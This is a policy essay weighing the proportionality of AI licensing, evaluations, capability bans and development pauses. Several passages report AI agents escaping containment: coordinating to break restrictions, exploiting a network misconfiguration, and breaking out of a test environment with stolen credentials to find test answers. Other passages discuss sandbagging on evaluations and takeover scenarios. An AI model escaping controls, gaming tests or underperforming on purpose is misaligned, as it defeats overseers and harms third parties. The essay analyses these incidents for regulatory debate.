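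Delay can also cause the kind of harm that licensing is meant to prevent. A model that finds software flaws helps the people who fix them, and if attackers can get a similar model elsewhere, a month's delay gives them a month's advantage. Steel's consistency requirement would apply if that danger was as serious and as plausible as the one the licence addressed. A regulator can reduce this danger by approving a model for some users first. FRONTIER orders may apply to particular groups of people, uses or channels of access, and a licence could do the same, so that the maintainers of important software got the model while the review continued.

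#### Small firms

A sponsor of the FRONTIER Act says in a statement from the Office of Rep. Obernolte that tying the Act's coverage to large AI investments lets "smaller innovators" build technology instead of dealing with "unnecessary federal red tape". The spending test is better than one based on high revenue alone. A start-up that has earned $60 million in three years and spent $1 billion on AI is a large developer under the July text but not under California's law.

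Uncertainty about getting a licence would burden a new company more than the fees. An investor asked for 280 million dollars to train a model will want to know how likely the regulator is to refuse a licence. An established company can sell its older models while it waits for a decision, but a start-up may have nothing to sell. Publishing the licensing criteria would help both kinds of company, but especially start-ups.

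The July text also lets the regulator raise the thresholds for computation, revenue and spending but not lower them. This protection reassures small developers, but it may prove unwise. As developers get the same abilities from less computation, dangerous models will need fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and the regulator couldn't lower the threshold to cover them without a new law.

#### What would count as safe enough?

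Licensing also needs a standard for approval, and the wrong standard could make it pointless or ruinous. The July FRONTIER text doesn't require approval, but it defines mitigation as acceptable when the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and size of both.

This standard is a cost-benefit test, and it is lenient for very useful models. A model that is expected to bring $100 billion of benefits and could cause a $1 trillion catastrophe meets it as long as the probability of catastrophe is below 10 per cent. Few people would board an aircraft with a nearly 10 per cent chance of crashing, however much they valued the trip. A fixed upper limit on risk, like the one in British nuclear rules, would exclude such a model if the regulator could estimate the probability well enough to apply the limit. Amodei proposes to block "unacceptable risks"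 but doesn't specify what level of risk is unacceptable.

### How much testing may a regulator demand?

Much of the burden of a licence would come from the evaluations it requires. Mougan and colleagues, several of whom work at the EU's AI Office, apply the three-step proportionality test to such evaluations. They write about the AI Act, which has no licensing, but a licensing authority would also have to ask whether its evaluations are proportionate.

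They measure an evaluation's effectiveness by its informational value, meaning how much it tells the regulator about the risk. To be suitable, an evaluation must reach a minimum on this measure, and they suggest four criteria:

- It is realistic, with the messy systems and incomplete information of a real attack.
- It is sensitive enough to detect meaningful changes in performance, so it is neither too easy nor too hard.
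- It is specific to the risk, for example by testing a skill that an attacker would need.
- It is rigorous, so that a repeat would give much the same result.

Burden has two parts. One is the money, computing and staff time needed to develop and run the evaluation, and the other is intrusion, such as access to sensitive parts of a model or a break in its service. An evaluation with effectiveness *e* and burden *b* is necessary for that level of effectiveness if no other evaluation has

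*e*′ ≥ *e* and *b*′ < *b*.

Among the evaluations that pass, a regulator can get more information only by imposing more burden. This resembles the dominance test for the city's water supply, with information in place of clean water.

Their example is a criminal who uses an AI model to find and exploit unknown flaws in open-source software. They compare three ways of testing for this. HonestCyberEval points the model to short pieces of code in which researchers have planted flaws, and is cheap to run. BountyBench is closer to how security experts work and has a wider range of tasks, but takes more effort to set up. CyberGym has the largest and most varied set of flaws and appears to be the most expensive. All three are arguably suitable for this scenario, though none covers every kind of cyberattack.

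Each method has lighter and heavier versions, which differ, for example, in the number of tasks. The figures below are invented to show how the frontier works. Effectiveness is scored from 0 to 100.

| Evaluation | Effectiveness | Burden (thousand euros) | On the frontier? |
|---|---|---|---|
| HonestCyberEval, light | 30 | 10 | Yes |
| HonestCyberEval, heavy | 40 | 60 | No, light BountyBench is better and cheaper |
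| BountyBench, light | 50 | 50 | Yes |
| BountyBench, heavy | 65 | 200 | Yes |
| CyberGym, light | 60 | 250 | No, heavy BountyBench is better and cheaper |
| CyberGym, heavy | 85 | 600 | Yes |

Requiring the heavy version of HonestCyberEval would fail the necessity step, because the developer could point to a cheaper option that gives the regulator more information. The heavy version of CyberGym passes that step even though it costs 600,000 euros. Whether requiring it is balanced depends on the model. That is a high price for confirming that a weak model is weak, but it is probably justified for a model that has already found serious flaws.

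The extra tasks buy statistical confidence. Suppose a model can exploit 2 per cent of the flaws in real software. In a test with 40 tasks, the chance that it fails all of them is

0.98⁴⁰ ≈ 45 per cent,

so the regulator could easily conclude that it has no such ability. With 400 tasks the chance is about 3 in 10,000.

Mougan and colleagues recommend testing in stages. A developer would start with something like HonestCyberEval. If the model fails even when given the flawed code, it is unlikely to succeed in the real world, and testing can stop. Success is much weaker evidence, because real attackers don't get such hints, so the developer would go on to BountyBench and perhaps CyberGym. Testing continues until the evaluators are confident enough in their estimate. Mougan and colleagues give this confidence considerable weight in the balancing step because EU law also includes the precautionary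 principle, which makes uncertainty about a model a reason for more testing.

The saving may be small for the models that a licensing law would cover, because they are the strongest available and many will pass the first stage immediately. Stopping after a failure also assumes that the model performed as well as it could, which is doubtful if it recognised the test and had some reason to do badly. Evaluators would need other evidence of its ability, such as its results on similar tasks in ordinary work, before treating a failure as reassuring.

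The method also gives no figure for informational value, which is the hardest part to quantify. No single scale exists for it, because one evaluation may reveal more about one aspect of a risk and less about another. The paper calls for research on this and accepts that part of the comparison will remain a value judgement. It also doesn't set a point at which a regulator who is still unsure must decide. That may not matter much for a duty to evaluate. But under a licensing rule the model is off the market in the meantime, so the law would have to specify what happens if the regulator is still unsure when there are no more tests to run.

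### Should rules wait for evidence of harm?

A more basic objection is that governments shouldn't restrict models for harms that nobody has seen. The engineer who writes as prof serious (2026), in *Regulating What We Do Not Understand*, warns against rules based on conjecture about what AI might do. Such rules can protect established companies and lock in design choices. A restriction justified by uncertainty may also prevent the experiments that would reduce that uncertainty. He would rather have an observatory with access to data, reports of near misses and a direct line to authorities that can act fast.

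Amodei gives a similar reason for Anthropic's earlier caution. In 2023 and 2024 it was unclear what form the dangers would take or how to test for them, so the company supported disclosure laws first. He argues that this has changed, above all since Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview showed that frontier models pose real risks to cybersecurity. That is good evidence for one of his four areas, but he says biological risks "may soon follow", so in the other areas his proposal still anticipates harm.

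The usual reply is that some harms can't be undone. If a chatbot gives bad tax advice that costs its users 10 million dollars a day, and the company needs 20 days to notice and fix it, waiting for evidence costs 200 million dollars. If a published model helps people make a dangerous virus, no later fix is possible. Governor Gavin Newsom of California accepted this reasoning in 2024, writing that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" (Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, 2025), even as he vetoed a bill that would have prohibited the release of models with an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. The reply is therefore a good argument against waiting for victims, but it doesn't show whether licensing is better than the milder measures.

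The engineer's position is also partly compatible with licensing. He wants authorities to be able to act on test results and near misses before anyone suffers harm, and testing before release produces that kind of evidence. He mainly objects to refusing a model when the tests have found nothing. The circularity he describes is a strong objection to requiring approval for training, because a model that nobody may build can't be studied. It is a weaker objection to requiring approval for release, since the developer and its evaluators can keep experimenting on the unreleased model. They would miss only what wide use reveals, such as how many people try to misuse the model, and a limited release could provide some of that evidence.

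Licensing is therefore easiest to defend when a company wants to publish the parameters of one of the most capable models. For models that stay on a company's own computers, requiring 30 days' notice before release and letting the regulator block a release would probably provide most of the same protection with less delay, as long as the regulator has enough skilled evaluators to assess the model in that time. A government without such evaluators would gain little from either licensing or the notice rule.

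## Would banning particular AI capabilities be proportionate?

A ban on a capability, unlike a licensing rule, makes any model with that capability illegal, however well its developer guards it. On 23 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed such a ban in the US Congress, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act.

### What the bill would outlaw

According to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, the bill defines artificial superintelligence as either a system that exceeds human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or one that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

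The ban also extends to systems that might be steps on the way. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) quotes the definition of a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", which is any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six. From Reason's account and Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), they include the capacity to:

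- automate or greatly accelerate AI research and development;
- get round restrictions to hack into computers;
- help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons;
- deceive humans;
- modify its own functions.

A system with even one of these traits would be illegal to develop, possess, fund or deploy, including inside the company that built it.

A new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence would enforce the ban. According to a summary by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, it would monitor frontier systems at every stage and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and the destruction of any superintelligence. Once the department had set rules, ending a temporary pause, companies would need a charter to work on advanced AI. They would also have to submit plans before developing a system and get approval before releasing it. The department's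 head would have complete access to their digital and physical infrastructure, as Wilkins (2026) reports in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*.

People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years or be barred from working in the industry for 10 years, and companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". The criminal penalties cover reckless as well as intentional violations.

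The bill had little chance in the Republican Congress of 2026, but Democrats take over in January 2027. Casar now also wants a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs better AI.

The campaign group ControlAI drafted the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced in the British Parliament. The bill covers systems that could seriously damage national security through their ability to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the relevant human authorities, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. This definition does not compare AI with human intelligence. The bill would also provide for monitoring and restricting precursors, create criminal offences and oblige the government to seek a global ban. Bills from individual MPs rarely become law.

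### Can regulators measure what the law bans?

A ban is suitable only if regulators can recognise the banned thing. Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI ‘Superintelligence’* compares the plan to the treatment of enriched uranium, and the sponsors modelled their prison sentences on those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. But an inspector can measure how enriched a sample of uranium is, and by international convention it is "highly enriched" at 20 per cent uranium-235. The traits in the bill have no such scale, and useful work often needs the same skills:

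| Trait | Useful work that needs the same skill | Difficulty for a test |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating AI research | Safety research, cheaper models | Somebody has to decide how much is "greatly" |
| Hacking | Finding flaws before attackers do | The same test result can indicate a good defender or a good attacker |
| Helping to design weapons | Developing vaccines and antidotes | Much of the danger depends on what the user already knows |
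| Deceiving humans | Writing fiction, training staff to spot fraud | Nearly every language model can write a convincing lie |
| Modifying its own functions | Correcting its own errors | Saving a note for later use might count |

The bill seems to target the wrong property by banning the ability to deceive. A model that writes a scammer's lines for a training course has this ability, and so does a model that lies to its developer about what it has done. The second model is dangerous because it tends to deceive people who haven't asked for it. A ban on the ability would cover both models, but regulators could test for the tendency instead.

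Accelerating AI research, the trait that matters most to the sponsors, is also the one with the most data. The *Technical primer* from the UK government's AI Security Institute describes the automation of research as gradual, with full automation as the endpoint. AI systems already write code and run experiments, while people still set the priorities. In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, Lorica (2026) asks whether using a coding agent to improve a training pipeline would count as self-improvement, and doubts that a ban without an enforceable definition would prohibit anything in particular.

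Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that in November 2026 the evaluator METR published estimates for Anthropic. METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the acceleration. If the law defined "greatly accelerate" as doubling the speed of research, the best estimate would be right at the threshold. But if AI accounted for 60 per cent of the increase, AI alone would have raised the speed to only 1.6 times, and the models would be legal.

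Another measure gives a different picture. Anthropic reported that by August 2026 AI was completing 26 per cent of its AI research work with only high-level supervision, up from 1 per cent five months earlier, according to GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*. If that work had previously taken 26 per cent of the time and now took none, and nothing else changed, the research would go

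1 / (1 − 0.26) ≈ 1.35 times as fast.

The real effect could be larger, because AI also helps with the other 74 per cent, or smaller, because experiments still have to wait for computers. Either way, a law limiting the share of work that AI does would differ from one limiting the speed of research.

A more exact definition helps but doesn't end the argument. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which requires that progress be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and that AI plausibly be the cause. Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, while Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from METR's report that Anthropic already had. Under the bill, a similar disagreement about timing could determine whether someone goes to prison.

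How much a model accelerates research also depends partly on the organization using it. The same model might double the pace of research at a laboratory with a million chips and do almost nothing for a university department with fifty, so a regulator can't determine its effect by testing the model alone.

Errors also accumulate, because failing any one of the six tests would make a model illegal. If each test wrongly flagged 5 per cent of harmless models, and the errors were independent, the chance that a harmless model failed at least one would be

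1 − 0.95⁶ ≈ 26 per cent.

#### The meaning of "could lead to"

The bill's phrase "could lead to" resembles the knowledge condition of mere possibility. In Steel's example, that condition made the precautionary principle forbid its own remedy. A national ban could also lead to superintelligence, if researchers moved somewhere with weaker safeguards and built it there. To avoid this problem, the bill would need a stricter condition, such as a scientifically plausible mechanism.

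AI research has such a mechanism, because better AI can do more research and so produce better AI, although experts at the workshop behind CSET's *When AI Builds AI* (2026) disagreed about how far this process could go. The mechanism is much less clear for some of the other traits. A model that helps a terrorist design a virus is dangerous whether or not anyone builds a superintelligence, and that skill doesn't make a superintelligence more likely. The direct harm it can do is a better reason for lawmakers to ban or restrict it. They would then have to define how much help with weapons is too much, but it is easier to test whether a model exceeds that limit than whether a trait "could lead to" something that doesn't exist.

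#### Can developers remove a capability?

The bill's sponsors expect the department to supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities. Developers can train a model to refuse certain requests, but the knowledge remains, and someone with access to the parameters can train the refusals away. Leaving dangerous texts out of the training data can keep a model from learning the knowledge at all. This works best for specialised knowledge that a model is unlikely to work out from general chemistry, such as the steps for making a particular nerve agent.

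A ban works less well for broad skills. The sponsors point out that people have already used AI to create new viruses. But doctors might use viruses that kill harmful bacteria to treat resistant infections, and designing those takes much of the same biology as designing dangerous ones. Similarly, a model that didn't understand deception couldn't recognise a fraudulent email.

To account for hidden abilities, the sponsors' summary of 3 September covered any system that somebody could "easily" modify to reach the human level. This would prevent a developer from switching off an ability for the test and restoring it later. But it also makes the law depend on what other people might do to a model and how easily they could do it.

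### Would restricted access and secure storage be enough?

The milder alternatives to a ban leave the capability in place and control who can use it. They work differently against misuse than against loss of control.

Suppose 1,000 people a year would try to get help with biological weapons from a model. Identity checks turn away 95 per cent of them, and refusals and monitoring stop 90 per cent of the remaining 50, so 5 people get through. If people who can fake their credentials are also better at getting round refusals, refusals and monitoring might stop only half of the 50, and 25 would get through. A ban that worked would let none through, and even 5 may be too many if one of them could start a pandemic.

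An intermediate option is to ban the ability in general-purpose models but let a few secure laboratories keep a specialised model for vaccine research, much as governments let some laboratories handle dangerous pathogens. This would probably give nearly as much protection as a total ban, as long as nobody stole the model. The bill's prohibition on possession, read literally, would rule this option out, and is the hardest part of the bill to defend as necessary.

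Loss of control is different because a model could cause harm before any customer has access to it, so the relevant safeguards are inside the company. Lorica, who thinks an AI catastrophe is unlikely and is cautious about new regulation, still supports security requirements for training, monitoring for unauthorised activity by AI agents, and real access for independent evaluators. He describes how OpenAI cut off live internet access during training, added layers of isolation and used its strongest models to test these defences. He also thinks it is practical, at least in principle, to require developers to evaluate an internal model before using it to build the next one, but he doubts that a company's own assessment would be enough.

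The sponsors can answer that containment is already failing. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, describes an episode in which over 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI found a way onto the internet, exchanged tens of thousands of messages and coordinated to break the company's restrictions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. Lorica reports that in September an internal OpenAI model exploited a network misconfiguration to gain limited internet access, and that the company paused some training while it strengthened its safeguards.

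These incidents support stricter security more directly than they support a ban, since a company can correct a misconfiguration. But they are poor evidence that the corrected system would contain a much more capable model. The manufacturer of a feed additive could show that a milder measure was equally effective only if the measure worked under every hypothesis that scientists couldn't exclude. Nobody can exclude the hypothesis that a superintelligence would defeat any containment people could build. By that test, a ban on systems able to overpower humanity is necessary. This reasoning doesn't apply to a model that merely writes good research code, because people can still switch it off.

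### Does the ban cover models already in use?

Whether the bill is balanced depends heavily on the wording of its first definition, and on which humans lawmakers have in mind. Suppose a model takes 100 cognitive tests in different fields, with these invented results:

| Compared with | Tests on which the model does better | Exceeds humans in most domains (bill as introduced) | Matches or exceeds humans across a broad range (3 September summary) |
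|---|---|---|---|
| An average adult | 85 | Yes | Yes |
| An average professional in each field | 45 | No | Probably |
| The best specialist in each field | 10 | No | Unclear |

The sponsors narrowed the definition between the two texts, but the new one would still cover this model if "human" means an average adult. The example is close to a real case. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that on the day Sanders announced the bill, OpenAI released Astra, a model that the company's president, Greg Brockman, said could be powerful enough to qualify as artificial general intelligence. That term usually means AI at about the human level, so a model that only matched people might fall under the September summary but not under the bill as introduced.

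The precursor clause makes the problem worse. Reason notes that the sponsors said, when they introduced the bill, that today's models "can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers" and "can automate research to build smarter AI". Both abilities are close to traits on the list, so by the sponsors' own description, the bill would outlaw leading models that people already use. The sponsors may want this, but they have mostly defended the bill as a ban on machines that nobody has built yet, and the two bans would impose very different burdens.

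A ban on future systems would deprive people of the benefits those systems might have brought. ITIF (2026), a technology think tank, calls the bill a "profound mistake" because more capable AI could speed up medicine and research, raise productivity and lower costs for families. A ban that covered released models would also take away tools people rely on, and companies would have to rebuild whatever depended on them.

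The loss would be partial. Casar said that he was excited about medical breakthroughs and that the bill wouldn't pause all AI. A system that only reads X-rays or predicts the shapes of proteins doesn't exceed people in most domains, however good it is at its one task. But researchers increasingly rely on general models that can read papers, write code and plan experiments, and specialised tools would replace only some of what those models do.

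### Why a narrow limit passes more easily

A ban on giving substantial help with biological weapons is narrower than a ban on general intelligence above a certain level. Evaluators can test for such help by giving novices the same laboratory tasks with and without the model. The public would lose little, because few people need to know how to make a pathogen spread more easily, and those who do can work in secure laboratories. The EU's new ban on AI systems that produce sexual images of people without their consent is similarly narrow. Regulators can recognise the forbidden output, and the legitimate uses of image generators don't depend on it.

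A general limit costs far more, but the harm it is meant to prevent may also be far greater. The earlier break-even formula, *p* > *c* / (*fL*), can compare the two. The figures are again invented, with costs and losses measured against a year of world output:

| | Limit on help with biological weapons | Limit on general intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per year (*c*) | 0.001 per cent of output | 3 per cent of output |
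| Loss prevented (*L*) | 0.2 years' output | 50 years' output |
| Share of the risk removed (*f*) | Half | Half |
| Break-even probability per year | 0.01 per cent | 0.12 per cent |

The general limit needs a probability twelve times as high, even though the disaster it is meant to prevent is 250 times as large. Someone who puts the yearly risk of extinction from superintelligence at 1 per cent would support both limits. But the result is sensitive to *f*. If a ban in one country removed only a twentieth of the risk, because other countries carried on developing the technology, the general limit would need a yearly probability of 1.2 per cent.

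Narrow limits leave a serious gap, because a model with no knowledge of weapons could still be hard to control if it were good enough at planning, persuasion and computer security, which are general skills. The narrow limit passes the proportionality test more easily partly because it does not address the threat that most worries the bill's supporters. It can still be a good law, but it is not a substitute for their bill.

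### If the harm is extinction

Supporters of the ban can argue that most regulation relies on correcting mistakes, which is impossible if the mistake kills everyone. Some supporters work at AI companies. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) quotes Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, who thinks an existential catastrophe is the "most likely outcome" of the current path. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, also supports the bill but is less certain of the outcome, saying that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong".

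This argument is compatible with the Communication, which accepts that a total ban may sometimes be the only possible response. A government could set a limit above zero on the risk of extinction, as British regulators do for deaths from nuclear plants, and conclude that only a ban would keep the risk within that limit.

The lexical model of precaution also favours a ban, whatever the economic losses, if the ban lowers the total probability of extinction. Critics could still object that superintelligence might prevent other catastrophes, such as an engineered pandemic. Both sides would then have to estimate how a ban would affect extinction risk from all causes, and critics would need to argue that superintelligence would reduce that risk more than it would add to it.

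Casar also said that relying on companies' voluntary commitments, based on their own tolerance for risk, "is not how this works in any other industry". Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic have promised to stop or delay development in some circumstances, but each would judge for itself when those circumstances had arrived.

All this supports banning the second kind of system in the bill, one able to destroy or disempower humanity. It supports banning the first kind much less strongly, since a system could outperform people on most written tests without being able to overpower anyone. The British definition describes the danger more closely, though "circumvent" is broad enough that a powerful hacking tool might qualify.

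#### Vague laws and criminal penalties

Resistbot's public petition, *Support the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, responds to complaints about vague definitions by citing the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's point that laws often regulate categories whose boundaries need expert interpretation. It may also be too late to act by the time anyone can prove that a system is superintelligent.

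This is a good reason to give a regulator discretion, but a poor reason to imprison people who misjudge where the boundary is. The department could publish its tests and thresholds and order a company to stop when a model comes close to a threshold, with criminal penalties for anyone who ignores the order. A company would then know when it was breaking the law, and the department could still act before it had proof of danger.

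Some critics share the sponsors' fear. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, said Sanders and Casar deserved credit for taking superintelligence seriously, but that "a more measured approach is necessary to get this right". He had earlier called for an enforceable and verifiable agreement between the United States and China. The sponsors also want international agreements, so he and the sponsors disagree partly about whether a national ban should come first.

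#### A permanent ban or a conditional one

The ban on superintelligence would be permanent, which is hard to reconcile with the Commission's requirement that precautionary measures be provisional. An earlier appeal by Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others fit that requirement better. *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026) quotes their call for a prohibition "not lifted before there is broad scientific consensus" that development will be safe and controllable, and strong public support.

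The prohibition could also last indefinitely, because nobody has defined "broad scientific consensus". Researchers can't test the safety of a superintelligence without building one, so the evidence would have to come from weaker systems, for example from years of trials in which models cleverer than their monitors failed to escape. That research needs models that are good at hacking and deceiving people, which the precursor clause would prohibit even for people studying how to control such models. A conditional ban would therefore need an exception for this research, under strict security.

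## Would a pause in frontier AI development be proportionate?

A pause stops companies from building more capable models, whatever those models could do. It is broader than a ban on particular capabilities, but its supporters intend it to be temporary. During 2026, legislators, AI companies, their employees and campaign groups all made proposals that involved pausing or slowing development, though these differed more than headlines suggested.

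### Four proposals

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act includes a temporary pause as well as a permanent ban. Sanders and Casar want advanced AI development to stop until a new federal regulator is running and has set clear rules and procedures for reviewing models. The pause would apply only in the United States, though the bill also directs the government to seek international agreements. Roll Call reports that Casar acknowledged that some people, including in the tech industry, oppose a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement.

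Anthropic made a more conditional proposal on 4 June in *When AI builds itself*. The company described how AI was doing a growing share of AI development work and warned that AI systems might eventually build their own successors. It wanted the world to have the option of slowing or pausing development before people lost control. Anthropic expected to pause if other developers at or near the frontier also paused, in a way that everyone could verify. It noted that a credible pause must specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates", but did not propose answers.

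In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They wanted to be able to pause later, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said "they don't want a pause" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

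Public Citizen and three other nonprofits went furthest on 12 November, when they sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), they argue that the companies have no reliable way to control their systems and "must be stopped". Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists recursive self-improvement and the development of artificial general intelligence among the practices the plaintiffs call unlawful. The head of one plaintiff, the Alliance for Secure AI, had asked in September for something more measured than the Sanders–Casar ban.

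| Proposal | Who would stop | When | What would end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders–Casar pause | Developers of advanced AI in the United States | Once the bill became law | A working regulator with rules and reviews |
| Anthropic's coordinated pause | Leading developers in several countries | When AI improves itself too fast, with the exact trigger left open | Left open |
| *Pacing the Frontier* | Nobody yet | No date | Not applicable |
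| Lawsuit | The companies sued | If a court orders it | A later decision by the court |

### The refusal at the United Nations

On 23 September, Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the UN Security Council for international safeguards. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, replied that worries about control of AI were "not a reason to pause its further development", according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). He also rejected any new global governance structure. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, didn't ask for a pause either. He wanted countries to be free to choose their AI technology and to promote open-source models, which would make a pause harder to enforce.

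Other governments were more sympathetic. *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026) reports that 22 countries adopted a declaration that AI must stay under human control, and that the UN Secretary-General called for "responsible pacing". But most of the leading developers are American or Chinese, so no group of countries can arrange an effective pause without the United States and China.

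The American refusal rules out a verified international pause for now, but it isn't evidence that one would be disproportionate. A government that declines to negotiate an agreement also has a weak case for citing the lack of one as its reason not to pause. Roll Call reports that President Trump told the General Assembly the United States was leading China "by a lot". If so, the United States could more easily accept a short pause than if the two countries were level.

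The US and Chinese governments have at least started to talk about accidents. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) credits the White House with steps to set up an incident reporting hotline with China. A hotline can't show whether a company has stopped training a model, but it would give both sides some experience of sharing information about AI.

### Is the danger well enough supported?

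To apply Steel's consistency test, suppose the harm condition is an outcome at least as bad as 100 million deaths and the knowledge condition is a scientifically plausible mechanism.

The fear is that AI systems will take over AI research and improve faster and faster while developers can't reliably make them behave as intended. Faults that did little damage in weak systems would then become disastrous in strong ones before anyone had found and corrected them.

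There is direct evidence for the second part. In July OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and used stolen credentials to enter the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The models were looking for the answers to a test they were taking. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) warns that within 6 to 12 months a group of agents with similar faults but greater abilities might be able to take over the internet, possibly causing hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

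That would be less than 1 per cent of a year's world output, so it wouldn't be a catastrophe by the standard Steel applied to the carbon tax. The case for a pause therefore rests on what more capable systems could do, and the evidence for that is more indirect.

Critics dispute Anthropic's warning that AI could soon start improving itself. In June the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa said that the company's figures on AI-written code showed a helpful tool, not "a great leap", according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. METR's November estimate that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before makes the acceleration harder to deny. But Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic Tries to Revive the AI Pause* (2026) argues that self-improving software wouldn't become autonomous and all-powerful, and faster progress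 alone doesn't refute this.

The plaintiffs in the November lawsuit rely partly on the executives' own warnings, such as Amodei's estimate of a 25 per cent chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly". These are evidence that well-informed people are worried, but not of how the harm would occur, and the future could go really badly without 100 million deaths. The incidents are better evidence. Together with the measured acceleration, they are probably enough to show a plausible mechanism for the harm, though not to prove it.

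### What harm could a pause cause?

#### A less careful rival

If one company stops, another may overtake it. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that Amodei says the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of China. So there is good evidence that one company, or American companies alone, would lose the lead if they paused for long.

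A pause that let a rival take the lead would be catastrophic only if the rival were less careful and the company that paused could have prevented the disaster by staying ahead. If staying ahead would not have prevented it, the rival would have built the same dangerous system a few months later anyway, and the pause would have made little difference.

The evidence that a pause would lead to this disaster depends on the evidence that advanced AI is dangerous, so it can't be stronger, but it can be nearly as strong. In the notation used earlier, a precaution passes only if *p* < *k* ≤ *a*, where *p* is the strength of the evidence against the precaution and *a* is the strength of the evidence against the activity. If careless rivals are close behind, *p* is almost as high as *a*, so hardly any knowledge condition *k* will satisfy both inequalities.

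Someone who thinks AI could never escape human control can't consistently fear that a rival will lose control of it. They could still fear that an authoritarian government would use powerful AI to dominate other countries, which is one of the reasons Amodei gives for opposing a pause.

#### A jump when the pause ends

Companies could keep buying chips and looking for better methods during a pause. Suppose the computation they can use for training triples each year. After a two-year pause, they could train a model with nine times the computation of the last one. They would have skipped the intermediate model, which might have revealed faults while those faults were still manageable.

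This is a plausible way for a pause to cause the disaster it was meant to prevent, but the remedy is fairly simple. The rules could allow each new model only a limited increase over the previous one, with time for testing between them. Limiting the supply of chips would also help. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, which Sanders introduced in the U.S. Senate in March 2026, would stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passed safeguards, though companies could still build them abroad.

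#### Delayed medicine

Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years. Roughly 60 million people die each year worldwide. If advanced AI would eventually prevent a tenth of those deaths, each year of delay would lead to about 6 million more deaths.

Even a one-year delay would be a catastrophe by the measure Steel applied to climate change. If the threshold is 100 million deaths, a one-year delay would not be a catastrophe, but a 20-year delay would, because it would result in 120 million deaths. Whether a pause passes the consistency test can therefore depend on its length.

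The evidence for this loss is weaker than the evidence that rivals would catch up. During a pause, researchers could keep using existing models and specialised systems for designing drugs. In its June post, Anthropic also pointed out that greater intelligence can't reveal what a drug does over decades of use. Clinical trials would take time with or without a pause. Still, a supporter of the pause shouldn't dismiss the loss because the evidence is weaker, since the AI takeover they fear is also a forecast about systems nobody has built.

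### Pausing alone or together

A rough calculation shows why it matters so much who takes part. Suppose that only the first company to build a very powerful system can cause a catastrophe. A careful company has a 4 per cent chance of causing one and a 70 per cent chance of being first. Its careless rival has an 8 per cent chance of causing one. A pause gives a company time to halve its own risk, but if the careful company pauses alone, its chance of being first falls to 20 per cent. The total risk, in per cent, is:

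- no pause: 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 8 = 5.2
- the careful company pauses alone: 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8
- both pause: 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 4 = 2.6

In this case, pausing alone increases the risk, while pausing together halves it. But if the rival were just as careful, with a 4 per cent risk, the total risk would be 4 per cent without a pause and 3.6 per cent if one company paused alone. People who disagree about a unilateral pause may therefore be disagreeing about how careful the competitors are.

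A national pause falls between these cases. It would stop American companies from racing each other, and they would keep their lead if it ended before Chinese companies caught up. The Sanders–Casar pause isn't required to end by then, and creating a department and writing its rules could easily take more than a year. An injunction in the California lawsuit would cover even fewer developers, since other American companies could continue development.

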